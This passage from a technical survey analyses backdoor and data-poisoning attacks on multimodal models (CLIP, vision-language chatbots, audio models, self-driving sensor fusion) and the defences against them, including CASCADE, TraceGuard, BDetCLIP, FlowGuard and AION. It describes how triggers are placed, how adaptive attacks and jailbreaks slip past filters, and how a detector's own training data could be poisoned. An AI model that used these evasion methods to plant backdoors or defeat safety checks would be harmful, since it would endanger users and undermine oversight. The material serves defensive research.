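The AUROC figures exaggerate CASCADE's lead. Chen and colleagues report averages of 0.987 for CASCADE and 0.929 for DAO, but some of the DAO figures can't be right. A filter that catches all the poison while flagging a share $f$ of clean pairs must have an AUROC of at least $1-f$. DAO does this for the plain patch while flagging 2.06% of clean pairs, so its AUROC must be at least 0.979, yet the reported value is 0.953. That value and those for the overlay, the warping and the stripes are identical to those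 Huang and colleagues published for a vision transformer. Chen and colleagues' main tests use ResNet-50, for which Huang and colleagues reported values between 0.997 and 0.999 on these four triggers, though at lower poisoning rates.

When Chen and colleagues ran CASCADE without its second stage, BadCLIP succeeded 89.27% of the time, compared with 0.26% with both stages. This difference is also hard to explain. As they describe the algorithm, the second stage only adds pairs to those the first has accepted, so it can't remove poison that the first stage let through. Either the additional clean pairs diluted the poison, or the run without the second stage used a different training set.

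### Attackers who expect the filter

Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against CASCADE itself. They tried to weaken the first stage with a faint trigger, computed to move any picture's embedding towards the average embedding of captions about the target. They tried to weaken the second stage by varying the captions, either paraphrasing the templates or replacing them with independently written descriptions of the target.

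When the filter was set to catch every poisoned pair, the trigger alone raised the share of clean pairs flagged to 8.76%. That share was 10.99% with paraphrases and 11.38% with new descriptions. After filtering, the attacks succeeded 8.5% to 11.0% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% without a defence. As with BadCLIP, some of the remaining success may come from the computed trigger alone, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often that trigger works against a model trained on clean data.

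CASCADE had to flag more clean pairs (15.44%) under the unmodified BadCLIP attack than under any of these adaptive attacks, so stronger adaptive attacks are probably possible. The computed trigger also targets only CLIP's similarity between picture and caption, not the captioning model's prediction. Chen and colleagues suspect that CASCADE holds up because the captioning model's space differs from the one the attacker optimised for. They didn't test an attacker who also computes the trigger through the captioning model to try to make the predicted caption name the target.

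### How many flagged pairs are poisoned

A false-alarm rate of 5.79% sounds low, but clean pairs vastly outnumber poisoned ones. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the data, $R$ the share of poison that the filter catches and $F$ the share of clean pairs that it flags, then the poisoned share of the flagged pairs is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

A dataset of 3 million pairs with 0.5% poisoned contains 15,000 poisoned pairs. A filter that catches all of them with CASCADE's average false-alarm rate also discards about 173,000 clean pairs, so about 8% of the pairs it flags are poisoned. The table repeats the calculation for lower poisoning rates, assuming the same false-alarm rate.

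| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Clean pairs discarded | Poisoned share of flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15,000 | 173,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 174,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 174,000 | 0.17% |

The last row is the most realistic for an attacker with little money. Huang and colleagues cite estimates that an attacker could buy expired domains that used to host some of a web dataset's images and poison 0.01% of the dataset for about $10, or 0.1% for about $10,000. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 pairs for a backdoor that worked half the time. But Chen and colleagues tested nothing below 0.3%. With so few poisoned pairs, the 100 largest gaps might mostly come from ordinary mistakes, which would give the second stage the wrong references.

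Losing 6% of the clean data may not matter much for accuracy. Huang and colleagues inspected the most isolated pictures in CC3M and found many placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Discarding those probably does no harm. But a filter can also remove useful data from particular classes. CASCADE's second stage discards doubtful pairs whose captions resemble the attacker's, so it may remove many genuine pictures of bananas. This would barely affect overall accuracy, because a model that never recognised a banana would lose only 0.1 percentage points on a test with 1,000 equally common classes.

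A developer could flag fewer clean pairs by accepting a few missed poisoned ones. CASCADE's AUROC was 0.9999 on seven of the nine attacks, which implies that flagging 1% of the clean pairs would be enough to catch roughly 99% of the poisoned ones. About a third of the flagged pairs would then be poisoned. But up to about 150 poisoned pairs would remain, half as many as Carlini and Terzis used.

### What the guarantee covers

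Chen and colleagues present conformal testing as a way to limit how much poison gets through. This limit assumes that the 100 reference captions and a new poisoned caption are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 101 is equally likely. The new caption is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is among the five least typical is 5/101. If the developer keeps pairs with $p$ up to 0.05, the chance of keeping this one is therefore below 5%.

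But CASCADE takes its reference captions from the pairs with the largest gaps, so they aren't a random sample of the poisoned captions. If an attacker had two targets, say bananas and volcanoes, and the volcano captions matched their pictures less closely, the references might all be about volcanoes. A banana caption would then look atypical, and CASCADE would keep it.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that between 92% and 98% of the references were actually poisoned. But even a set made up entirely of poisoned captions may not represent the other poisoned captions. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) help to separate this problem from contamination in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. They studied the usual arrangement, in which the references are clean except for a few unnoticed outliers. The outliers tend to have high scores, which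 raises the p-values and makes the test overly cautious. The equivalent in CASCADE is a clean caption among the poisoned references. It probably has a high score too, so more clean pairs are discarded but less poison gets through.

Selection is more dangerous. When Bashari and colleagues removed the highest-scoring references to get rid of outliers, they also removed genuine but unusual items. This left the references too uniform, and the error rate rose above the promised level. CASCADE selects by the gap between picture and caption, not by the caption score, so its selection could raise or lower the error rate, depending on whether the captions with the largest gaps are more alike than the rest.

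The experiments are more reassuring than the theorem. CASCADE's AUROC stayed above 0.98 with two or three targets at once, and above 0.87 even when Chen and colleagues filled 80% of a 50-caption reference set with clean captions.

The guarantee would be modest even if the assumption held. It covers only the second stage, not poisoned pairs that the first has already accepted. Five per cent of 15,000 pairs is 750, more than twice as many as Carlini and Terzis needed. A stricter threshold helps only a little, because with $n$ references a p-value can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes. With 100 references, the strictest usable threshold is about 1%, or 150 pairs.

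The 5% miss rate is also an average over possible reference sets. All the p-values in one dataset depend on the same 100 captions, so an unlucky set raises the miss rate for every poisoned pair. Under ideal conditions, the actual rate for a given set would typically lie between about 3% and 7%.

### Why the scoring model must be independent

CASCADE can detect a mismatch only if its own models don't share the backdoor. If its scoring image encoder has also learned to place patched pictures near "banana", the embedding of a patched dog picture will fit its false caption well. The captioning model receives the same embedding, so it also predicts a caption about bananas. Both similarities are high, so the gap between them is small and the first stage accepts the pair as clean. Training the captioner on trusted data doesn't prevent this if its input comes from a corrupted encoder.

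DAO, by contrast, needs a model that has learned the backdoor, because only such a model moves patched pictures away from the others. If the model used for filtering doesn't learn the backdoor but the final model does, DAO could miss the attack.

A model from a different organisation isn't necessarily independent. While searching CC3M for outliers, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar birthday-cake pictures with an identical caption, which nobody seems to have planted. When they searched for a trigger in their own CLIP model, they recovered a cake-like pattern that made 92% of ordinary photographs match that caption. The same search on a published OpenCLIP model, trained on the larger CC12M collection, gave a pattern that worked 99% of the time. Two searches with a shark as the target reached only 45% and 13%, so the cake result is probably more than an adversarial example. If one of these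 models scored training data for the other, a picture with the cake pattern would seem to match the cake caption.

The risk therefore depends on whether the attacker's images could have reached both training sets. A developer can reduce it by using an encoder trained before the suspect data appeared, or on a curated collection. A captioner with its own image encoder would add a second check. None of Chen and colleagues' tests used a scoring model that already contained the attacker's backdoor, so they don't show how quickly CASCADE would fail in that case.

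### Poisoned pairs that agree

Independence doesn't help when the caption fits the picture. Across 19 attacks, Li and colleagues found that CLIPScore caught 36.5% of the poisoned pairs on average while discarding 4.6% of the clean ones. It caught nearly all the poisoned pairs in attacks with plainly false captions, but 26% for BadCLIP++, which keeps part of the original caption, and none for Shadowcast and MP-Nav, which use plausible pairs to make a model confuse one concept with another. Chen and colleagues didn't test CASCADE on any of these three attacks.

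Huang and colleagues' detector did even worse in this comparison. They had reported almost perfect detection of a plain patch, but here it caught 4.8% of the pairs with such a patch while discarding 5.0% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. Li and colleagues used samples of 100,000 pairs instead of millions. One possible reason for the difference is that their scoring models hadn't learned the trigger well enough to distinguish the patched pictures from clean ones.

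Li and colleagues' own method, TraceGuard, looks for patterns across many pairs instead of judging each one alone. One of its six measures takes the ten pictures most similar to picture $i$ and checks whether their captions resemble its caption:

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest pictures}}\cos(t_i,t_j)$$

Other measures count repeated phrases or test whether deleting a phrase brings a caption closer to the captions of similar pictures. TraceGuard removes pairs that rank high on several measures. It removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs on average and discarded 5.4% of the clean pairs.

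An attack needs many examples that teach the same thing, so Li and colleagues expect such patterns to be harder to hide than a single mismatch. They still found ways around TraceGuard. When one attack alternated between two phrasings, the share of poison caught fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. TraceGuard also missed BadCLIP++ at all four poisoning rates they tested below 5%. On unpoisoned data, it removed 5–10% of the pairs from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources, so a flagged pair is not proof of an attack.

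## Disagreement checks on inputs at run time

A company that downloads a model usually can't filter the pairs used to train it, but it can check each input that a user submits. The checks below compare two or more readings of the same input, such as a chatbot's predictions with and without the picture. Depending on the method, the warning sign is either a large difference or an unusually small one.

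### Images that barely respond to the text

Niu, He and colleagues (2024) look for triggered images in a backdoored CLIP model in *BDetCLIP* by changing the class prompts but not the image. For each class, GPT-4 writes several sentences describing its visual features, such as the colour, body shape and fins of a goldfish. It also writes a random sentence about something unrelated, such as a busy street, which they add to the usual prompt "A photo of a goldfish". A clean image usually fits the detailed descriptions better than the prompts with random sentences added. The trigger determines a triggered image's position in the embedding space, and no description mentions it, so the image's similarity to the text should change less between the two sets of prompts.

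The score adds up the differences over all classes, because the defender doesn't know what the image shows:

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j}\big[\cos(E(x),d_j)-\cos(E(x),r_j)\big]$$

Here $E$ is the image encoder, $d_j$ is the average vector of the descriptions of class $j$, and $r_j$ is the vector of that class's corrupted prompt. For example, over 1,000 classes, a clean photograph with an average similarity of 0.24 to the descriptions and 0.20 to the corrupted prompts would score 40. A triggered image with averages of 0.21 and 0.20 would score 10. BDetCLIP flags images that score below a threshold.

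Niu and colleagues compared this method with three that alter the image instead. STRIP lays other pictures over it, SCALE-UP amplifies its pixel values, and TeCo applies noise, blur and other corruptions. The table gives the AUROC for two triggers with "ant" as the target, and the time each method took to check 50,000 images.

| Method | AUROC, patch | AUROC, faint overlay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
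| STRIP | 0.597 | 0.215 | 254 minutes |
| SCALE-UP | 0.740 | 0.670 | 9 minutes |
| TeCo | 0.934 | 0.974 | 638 minutes |
| BDetCLIP | 0.990 | 0.943 | 3 minutes |

BDetCLIP's AUROC was between 0.930 and 0.993 across three target classes and four attacks. It is fast because it doesn't process altered copies of each image. GPT-4 generated the texts for 101 kinds of food in about 17 minutes at a cost of $2.50, and a developer can reuse them for every image.

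If all the vectors have length 1, the score reduces to a dot product between the image's vector $x$ and one fixed vector:

$$\Omega(x)=x\cdot w,\qquad w=\sum_j(d_j-r_j)$$

BDetCLIP measures how far an image's embedding lies along a single direction, which runs roughly from irrelevant text towards descriptions of visible things. An attacker who controls training could add a loss term that gives triggered images a normal value along that direction. Niu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

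The BadCLIP attack by Liang and colleagues may already have a similar effect. It embeds patched images among photographs of real bananas, which respond normally to descriptions, and BDetCLIP's AUROC against it was only 0.694. After repair with CleanCLIP, the AUROC rose to 0.909, but the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time. The repair may have moved the patched images away from real bananas while leaving "banana" as their closest text.

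Niu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the lowest score in a small set of clean images, but they don't report how many triggered images this threshold catches. With 99 clean images in the set, a new clean image of the same kind has a 1% chance of scoring lower and causing a false alarm. A single clean image with an unusually low score could set the threshold so low that most triggered images pass.

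### Predictions with and without the picture

FlowGuard, which Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, checks inputs to chatbots that answer questions about images. It runs the chatbot on the question alone, on the image with the neutral request "Describe this image", and on the question and image together. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first word (or piece of a word) of the answer. With $P_t$ for the question alone, $P_v$ for the image alone and $P_m$ for both, FlowGuard calculates four numbers:

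$$R=1-\text{JSD}(P_t,P_v),\qquad S=\frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2}-H(P_m)$$

$$U_v=D(P_m\,\|\,P_t),\qquad U_t=D(P_m\,\|\,P_v)$$

Redundancy, $R$, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. $R$ is 1 when the question and the image lead to the same prediction and 0 when the predictions have nothing in common. Synergy, $S$, uses the entropy $H$, which is high when the model is uncertain. $S$ is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is on average with only one.

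The other two numbers, $U_v$ and $U_t$, measure how much one input dominates the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is large when the combined prediction favours words that were unlikely with one input alone. A high $U_v$ means that the image has moved the answer far from the prediction from the question alone, and a high $U_t$ means that the question has moved it far from the prediction from the image alone.

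If a user asks "What is this?" about a photograph of a cat, adding the image makes a vague prediction more certain, so synergy is positive. Yeon and colleagues contrast this with a user asking "What can I cook with this?" about a photograph of household chemicals. The combined prediction resembles neither of the separate ones, and synergy is negative.

An isolation forest, a method for finding outliers, learns the usual range of the four numbers from 10,000 harmless image–question pairs, with no attacks in the training data. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and flags an input if it takes only a few splits to separate that input from the rest.

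The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 on one of three safety benchmarks.

| Attack | Method | No defence | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks the harmful question openly | 38.2% | 3.2% |
| Many-shot | Puts many invented dialogues before the request | 58.4% | 14.2% |
| FigStep | Writes the instruction inside the image | 84.0% | 7.2% |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | Pairs an altered image with a generic text | 87.0% | 8.4% |
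| Colour cipher | Encodes forbidden words as colours in the image | 94.8% | 9.1% |
| Universal Master Key | Optimises an image and a text together | 96.0% | 8.7% |

Yeon and colleagues tested direct requests and nine jailbreaks, which try to get harmful answers from an ordinary model, but no backdoors. In their abstract, they report that the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 15%, but the two figures come from different attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, only the colour cipher and Universal Master Key started above 90%, and both fell to about 9%. The many-shot attack had the highest remaining rate, 14.2%, down from 58.4%.

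FlowGuard takes about 1.3 seconds per input and flags 2.4% of harmless inputs. With a threshold that flags only 0.1% of them, the average attack success rate rises from 8.2% to 14.8%. The method needs the probabilities of possible next words, which some commercial services don't provide.

Redundancy, the measure closest to a simple disagreement check, did badly on its own. On a benchmark where the harm comes from combining image and text, its AUROC was about 0.32, so attacks tended to look more normal than harmless inputs. Synergy alone had an AUROC above 0.88 on the attack benchmarks. A question and a picture usually contribute different information, so agreement between them is a poor indicator of safety.

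The formulas suggest that a backdoor would look different from these jailbreaks. Suppose a trigger in the picture makes the chatbot refuse every request. The chatbot would predict the refusal with near certainty in both runs that include the picture, so $H(P_v)$ and $H(P_m)$ would be close to 0. Synergy would then be about half of $H(P_t)$, which is positive, whereas negative synergy revealed many of the jailbreaks. The isolation forest might still flag the input for low redundancy, high $U_v$ or unusually high synergy, but Yeon and colleagues did not test this.

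FlowGuard's evaluation included an adaptive jailbreak that kept the four numbers close to their benign averages. Its success rate fell from 94.5% without this constraint to 42.1% with a moderate one and 6.8% with a strong one. Only the strong constraint brought the anomaly score below the threshold. But the search targeted the average benign input rather than the edge of the range that FlowGuard accepts, and the evaluation skipped settings between moderate and strong, so a better attack may exist.

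### Too little change and too much

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the opposite signal, that a backdoored model's output stays unusually constant when the picture changes. A model might word its caption slightly differently after a small change to an ordinary photograph. But if the photograph contains a trigger for a fixed response, the model repeats that response as long as the change leaves the trigger intact.

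Fang and colleagues use this signal during training, not to check inputs at run time. They make a copy of each training image with a small area masked, shuffled or replaced by noise. Part of the loss then penalises the model when it predicts nearly the same word probabilities for both versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{constant}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(p_i,\tilde p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $\tilde p_i$ are the predicted distributions for word $i$ with the original and the altered image. In OpenFlamingo, a captioning model, the full method reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 98.9% to 48.7%. Across six attacks, between 27.1% and 58.6% of triggers still worked.

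Most of this improvement came from a term in the loss that keeps the model's internal features similar for both versions. When Fang and colleagues added the terms one at a time, this one reduced the success rate from 98.1% to 65.6%. The penalty on constant outputs then lowered it to 53.7%, and a term against overconfident predictions lowered it to 48.7%.

STRIP lays other pictures over an input at run time and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, which would suggest a backdoor. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the success rate of a patch trigger only from 98.2% to 88.5%. In Niu and colleagues' tests, its AUROC against a faint overlay trigger was as low as 0.025 on a CLIP model with a vision transformer. Chance would give 0.5, so a score this low means that predictions for triggered images usually changed more than those for clean ones, probably because the added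 pictures obscured the trigger.

The embeddings of steered inputs are also unstable. Zhang and colleagues compared the embeddings of images with those of slightly altered copies. The average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary images and 0.37 for adversarial illusions, so a low value could serve as a warning. But illusions they designed to survive JPEG compression evaded this check.

The warning sign therefore depends on how the alteration affects the attack. The output changes too little if the trigger survives, but it may return to normal, and so change too much, if the alteration destroys a faint trigger or a finely computed pattern. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to flag both extremes, which causes more false alarms unless the thresholds are stricter.

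### When honest inputs conflict

The modalities in an input can also conflict without an attacker. People write sarcastic captions, put music over videos and upload the wrong transcript, and sensor readings can arrive at slightly different times. Suppose 1% of honest inputs contain a conflict and one input in 100,000 is an attack. A check that flagged every conflict would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. An operator might prefer to ask the user to confirm flagged inputs instead of rejecting them.

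*When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in emotion recognition where a confident error from one modality overrides the evidence from the others. A check of only the final answer would miss this disagreement.

Audio models often follow written text even when it contradicts the recording. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models recordings with false descriptions. Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy on questions about the sound fell from 87.8% to 1.7%, even though the prompt warned that the description might be inaccurate. The most resistant model on this task, Audio Flamingo 2, was right 35.3% of the time. Confidence, measured in two of the models, was about as high with false descriptions as with true ones, so checking for low confidence would not reveal the conflict.

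If a model's answer follows the text, the two will agree even when the recording contradicts both, so a check needs a separate reading of the audio. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins the Conflict?* that the information from the recording is still inside the model. When a recording and a text differed in one adjective, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording 33% of the time. This rose to 82% after Cho and colleagues disabled the parts of the network most important for processing the text.

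Asking the same model to write a transcript before it answers is a poor substitute. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) reports that transcribing first made models follow conflicting text more often. On the same benchmark, Gemini and GPT-4o showed a weaker preference for text, following it in 16.6% and 23.2% of conflicts, respectively. Reliance on text varies between models, so an operator would have to measure it for the model in use.

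Pictures can override sound in the same way. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sound in videos with unrelated sound, such as barking over footage of a church bell. PandaGPT and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still identified what was in the picture about as well as before, but identified the sound only 1–4% of the time. False captions reduced the accuracy of all four models tested.

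### Missing modalities and shared components

A disagreement check has nothing to compare when an input contains only one modality. For example, an attacker can send BadTextTower's trigger to an image search engine using only a text query. FlowGuard has a similar problem when a user uploads a picture and asks only "Describe this image". The image-only run and the combined run are identical, so the combined run adds no information and $U_t$ is 0.

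Models may also answer as if a missing modality were present. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sound with silence and asked what could be heard, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still gave the expected answer 59.2% of the time, presumably by guessing from the picture. A check would wrongly count this as agreement between sound and picture. PandaGPT failed to give coherent answers when black frames replaced the video, and a check might wrongly flag this as a conflict.

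Separate runs are not independent if they pass through the same poisoned component. In the backdoor infection that Wang and colleagues studied, all three of FlowGuard's runs would pass through the backdoored language model. If a picture sets off the backdoor in both runs that include it, those runs will agree on the attacker's response. In PandaGPT, an attacker could steer a picture and a sound towards the same region of the poisoned connector, and the two readings would also agree. Comparing the result with the output of a separately trained model would be a stronger test.

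### A hypothetical recording and its transcript

Speech systems already have disagreement checks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one that compares the transcripts of parts of a recording with the transcript of the whole, and another that compares the outputs of several speech recognisers. A transcript could also serve as the second reading in a shared embedding space.

A hypothetical voice assistant acts on the embedding of each recording. A separate recogniser writes a transcript, and the check measures the similarity between the recording's embedding and the transcript's. Ordinary recordings score about 0.50, and the assistant rejects anything below 0.30. Someone asks when the pharmacy opens, and an attacker adds a faint hiss that moves the recording's embedding close to that of "Unlock the front door". All the numbers in the table are invented.

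| Situation | Transcript | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recording | When does the pharmacy open? | 0.50 | Passes |
| Steered recording, independent recogniser | When does the pharmacy open? | 0.08 | Fails, and the check stops the attack |
| Recording steered to fool the recogniser too | Unlock the front door | 0.85 | Passes, and the attack succeeds |
| Steered recording, transcript made from the same embedding | Unlock the front door | 0.85 | Passes, and the attack succeeds |
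| Unaltered recording from a noisy street | When does the farm sea open? | 0.22 | Fails, a false alarm |

The check catches the steered recording only when the recogniser still transcribes the original question. More recognisers would be harder to fool all at once, but they would not help if every transcript came from the same steered embedding.

An upper limit on similarity could also help, because steered recordings, like the adversarial illusions in ImageBind, can score far above ordinary ones. But an attacker who knew the limit could stop the search when similarity reached 0.50.

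A transcript can't reveal a backdoor that leaves the words unchanged. An independent recogniser could correctly transcribe a recording with Fortier and colleagues' typewriter click, so the recording would pass the check even if the speech model mislabelled the speaker's emotion. Detecting that backdoor would require testing the emotion label itself, for example by checking whether it stays the same when other parts of the recording change. *STEP* (2026) also uses stability to detect audio backdoors.

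## Cameras, LiDAR and microphones

A self-driving car usually combines its sensors without a shared embedding space. In sensor fusion, a network joins the features of a camera image with those of a LiDAR scan, a set of 3D points that a laser scanner records. The network learns one task, such as drawing a box around every car, from labelled examples. This training doesn't make the camera features of a car resemble its LiDAR features, because the two only have to be useful together. A fusion model's camera and LiDAR features therefore can't be compared or searched against each other as ImageBind's embeddings can.

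Most backdoor research on vehicles concerns task models like these. Two kinds of findings also apply to shared embedding spaces: whether a trigger in one sensor's data can outweigh clean data from another, and how a sensor's own processing weakens a trigger. The fusion experiments don't show whether a backdoor planted through one sensor can be triggered through another, because the attacker uses the same sensor for both.

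### A camera trigger that shrinks a car

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked three fusion models by changing only the camera images and the labels. MVX-Net, the main target, projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image, looks up the image features at that position and attaches them to the point. The detector then uses the points and their attached features.

This process discards most of a visual trigger. LiDAR points are sparse, so a patch of 15 by 15 pixels typically contributes only 25 to 35 of its 225. The pixels kept differ between scenes, so the detector never receives quite the same pattern. Three older camera attacks succeeded 5% to 8% of the time on Focals Conv-F, which attaches features in a similar way. On MVX-Net they seemed to succeed 39% to 49% of the time, but those models often predicted small boxes even without a trigger.

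In BadFusion, the attacker instead puts the patch on the part of the car where the LiDAR points are densest, and makes it a single colour so that any selection of its pixels looks the same. An attacker on the road can't see the victim's LiDAR data, so a separate network predicts the densest area from the photograph alone. The attacker also shrinks the labelled boxes in the poisoned training examples by 75%.

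The attack succeeds when the predicted box is smaller. With 15% of the training data poisoned, the success rate was 95.28% on MVX-Net, 90.54% on Focals Conv-F and 92.44% on EPNet. (The text of *BadFusion* gives 94.30% for EPNet, but its table lists that figure for an attacker who has the LiDAR data.) Average precision on clean scenes fell from 93.75% to 88.65% on MVX-Net and rose slightly on the other two models.

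EPNet interpolates the camera features around each LiDAR point, so pixels between the points also affect its predictions. Two of the three older attacks succeeded against it more than 90% of the time without any special placement of the trigger. The protection in MVX-Net and Focals Conv-F therefore seems to come from sparse sampling rather than from disagreement between the sensors. Once the trigger reaches the sampled camera features, normal LiDAR data do little to stop the attack. The model learns this from the poisoned examples, which pair a normal LiDAR scan with a false box that only the patch predicts.

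JPEG compression stopped steered images on PandaGPT, but BadFusion still succeeded 94.98% of the time despite compression, because a patch of one colour has no fine detail to lose. BadFusion can fail when too few LiDAR points hit the patch, and it can shrink the bounding box of a neighbouring car if the two overlap in the image. A patch that was mostly one colour, like an emoji sticker, worked 79.51% of the time. In all these tests, the patch was added digitally.

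Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse case in *MOBA*, planting the backdoor through LiDAR and leaving the camera images clean during training. The physical trigger was a metal plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, with titanium dioxide paint that reflects laser pulses well from many angles. The attack succeeded 95.91% of the time on MVX-Net, so a trigger in either sensor can override the other sensor in the same model.

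An adapted version of BadFusion reached 63.26% in that test, but it also put a trigger in the LiDAR data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a camera trigger alone would work on the road. The two rates equal 47 and 31 out of 49, which suggests a small test. Similar-looking paper signs worked only about half the time, so the plate's reflection matters as well as its appearance.

Both attacks require false labels, which a reviewer might notice. Parsons and Li (2026) avoided false labels in *Mirage*, which attacks a detector that uses only LiDAR. They added a computed pattern of 250 points to correctly labelled cars, and the detector learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a car. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the detector misclassified 73% of pedestrians and cyclists that carried the same pattern. A check for disagreement between scene and label would not flag these training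 examples, just as an image–caption filter misses poisoned pairs in which the image and caption agree.

### Sound and video

In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared early and late fusion on videos of actions that a person can recognise by ear, such as playing an instrument. In early fusion, one classifier receives the features of both the video and the sound. In late fusion, separate video and audio networks score every action, and the system combines their scores.

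If the system adds the scores, a triggered video produces the attacker's action $t$ instead of the true action $c$ when

$$s^{\text{video}}_t-s^{\text{video}}_c>s^{\text{audio}}_c-s^{\text{audio}}_t$$

where $s$ is a network's score for an action. Suppose the trigger puts the attacker's action 8 points ahead in the video network, while the clean audio network puts the true action 5 points ahead. The attacker's action wins by 3 points. If the audio network had put the true action 10 points ahead, the attack would have failed.

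Hammoud and colleagues used eight visual triggers, including patches, motion blur and lagging frames. Their two audio triggers were a quiet 800 Hz tone and a band of high-pitched noise. The table gives the range of attack success rates.

| Trigger in | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 63.4–75.1% | 98.2–99.8% |
| Sound only | 71.0–77.9% | 92.2–93.7% |
| Both | 99.3–100% | 99.8–100% |

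Late fusion weakened every trigger that was present in only one modality, but most attacks still succeeded. The clean video network was 81.4% accurate on its own and the clean audio network 49.2%, yet sound triggers did at least as well against the clean video network as most visual triggers did against the clean audio network. The size of the gaps between a network's scores probably matters more than its accuracy. An attacker who controls the training of one network could therefore try to make its scores for the target action extreme. Limiting how much each modality can add to the total score might counter this, but Hammoud and colleagues tested neither the attack nor the limit.

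They suggest that a developer who outsources the training of one network could train the others in-house and use late fusion as a defence. But without any attack, late fusion was right 80.25% of the time, compared with 84.72% for early fusion, and did slightly worse than the video network alone.

An application that uses a shared embedding space has the same choice. It could join the vectors of a picture and a sound before classifying them, or classify each vector separately and then combine the results. The experiments on video suggest that the second method would give some protection against a backdoor in one encoder, though nobody seems to have measured this for ImageBind.

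### Checking that camera and LiDAR match in time

Fusion also depends on the sensor data describing the same moment. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this, called DejaVu. An intruder in the car's internal network delays one sensor's data or falsifies its timestamps, so that the car combines, for example, a current camera image with an old LiDAR scan. Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame reduced average precision in detecting cars by up to 88.5%, and delaying the camera data by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. DejaVu isn't a backdoor, because the attacker changes neither the sensor readings nor the model.

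The same group's defence, AION, is relevant to backdoors because it builds a small shared embedding space for cameras and LiDAR. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, train an encoder that turns the features of either sensor into a vector of 256 numbers. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the camera vector from moment $i$ and the LiDAR vector from moment $j$. Training minimises

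$$\sum_i(S_{ii}-1)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\lambda_{ij}\,\max(0,S_{ij})^2,\qquad \lambda_{ij}=\tanh\left(\frac{|i-j|}{\tau}\right)$$

The first sum pulls together vectors from the same moment, and the second pushes apart vectors from different moments. The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ is small for neighbouring moments, because a street looks much the same a tenth of a second later. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight grows with the time difference.

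While the car drives, AION fills a table with the similarities between recent camera and LiDAR vectors. It then uses dynamic time warping, a method for matching two sequences that may run at different speeds, to find the path through the table with the highest total similarity. The path starts at the oldest pair, ends at the newest and never goes back in time. With a window of $w$ moments, the anomaly score is

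$$a=w-\max_{\text{paths}}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{path}}S_{ij}$$

In a simplified case with three moments, vectors from the same moment have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If the streams are aligned, the best path runs along the diagonal and has a total similarity of 3, so the anomaly score is 0. If the camera lags by one step, the matching pairs lie beside the diagonal, the best path has a total of 2, and the score is 1.

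Shahriar and colleagues tested seven kinds of disruption, including frozen frames, random delays and frames in reverse order, on two driving datasets. The average AUROC was 0.9493 when only the camera stream was affected and 0.9495 when only the LiDAR stream was. The check takes 3.26 milliseconds, a small part of the 50 to 100 milliseconds a car typically has for each frame.

It works less well when an attacker disrupts both streams. The reported average AUROC of 0.9195 leaves out two of the seven disruptions. When both streams ran in reverse together, the AUROC was about 0.5, or chance, because each camera frame still matched its LiDAR scan. When both froze together, it was 0.13 on one dataset and 0.10 on the other. Including these results lowers the average to about 0.75.

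The formula may explain why frozen streams look even more normal than ordinary ones. If both sensors repeat the same moment, every similarity in the table is close to 1. A path through a three-by-three table can detour through five cells instead of three, so its similarities add up to about 5 and the anomaly score is about −2. AION could also flag unusually low scores, but a car waiting at a red light would produce them too. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors or other vehicle data, which could show whether the car is standing still.

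AION would probably not detect BadFusion, because a sticker on a car doesn't change the timing, and the camera image and LiDAR scan still show the same street. One version of AION also gets its features from the encoders of BEVFusion, the fusion model it protects, so a backdoor in the camera encoder could distort the vectors that AION compares.

An attacker could also poison AION's own training data. They could pair photographs containing a certain sticker with LiDAR scans from other moments and label the pairs as simultaneous. AION might then learn to give a high similarity whenever the sticker is visible, which would let the attacker hide a delayed stream by showing the sticker. Shahriar and colleagues assume that the data and the model are sound, so their results don't cover this case.

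### How robustness differs between modalities

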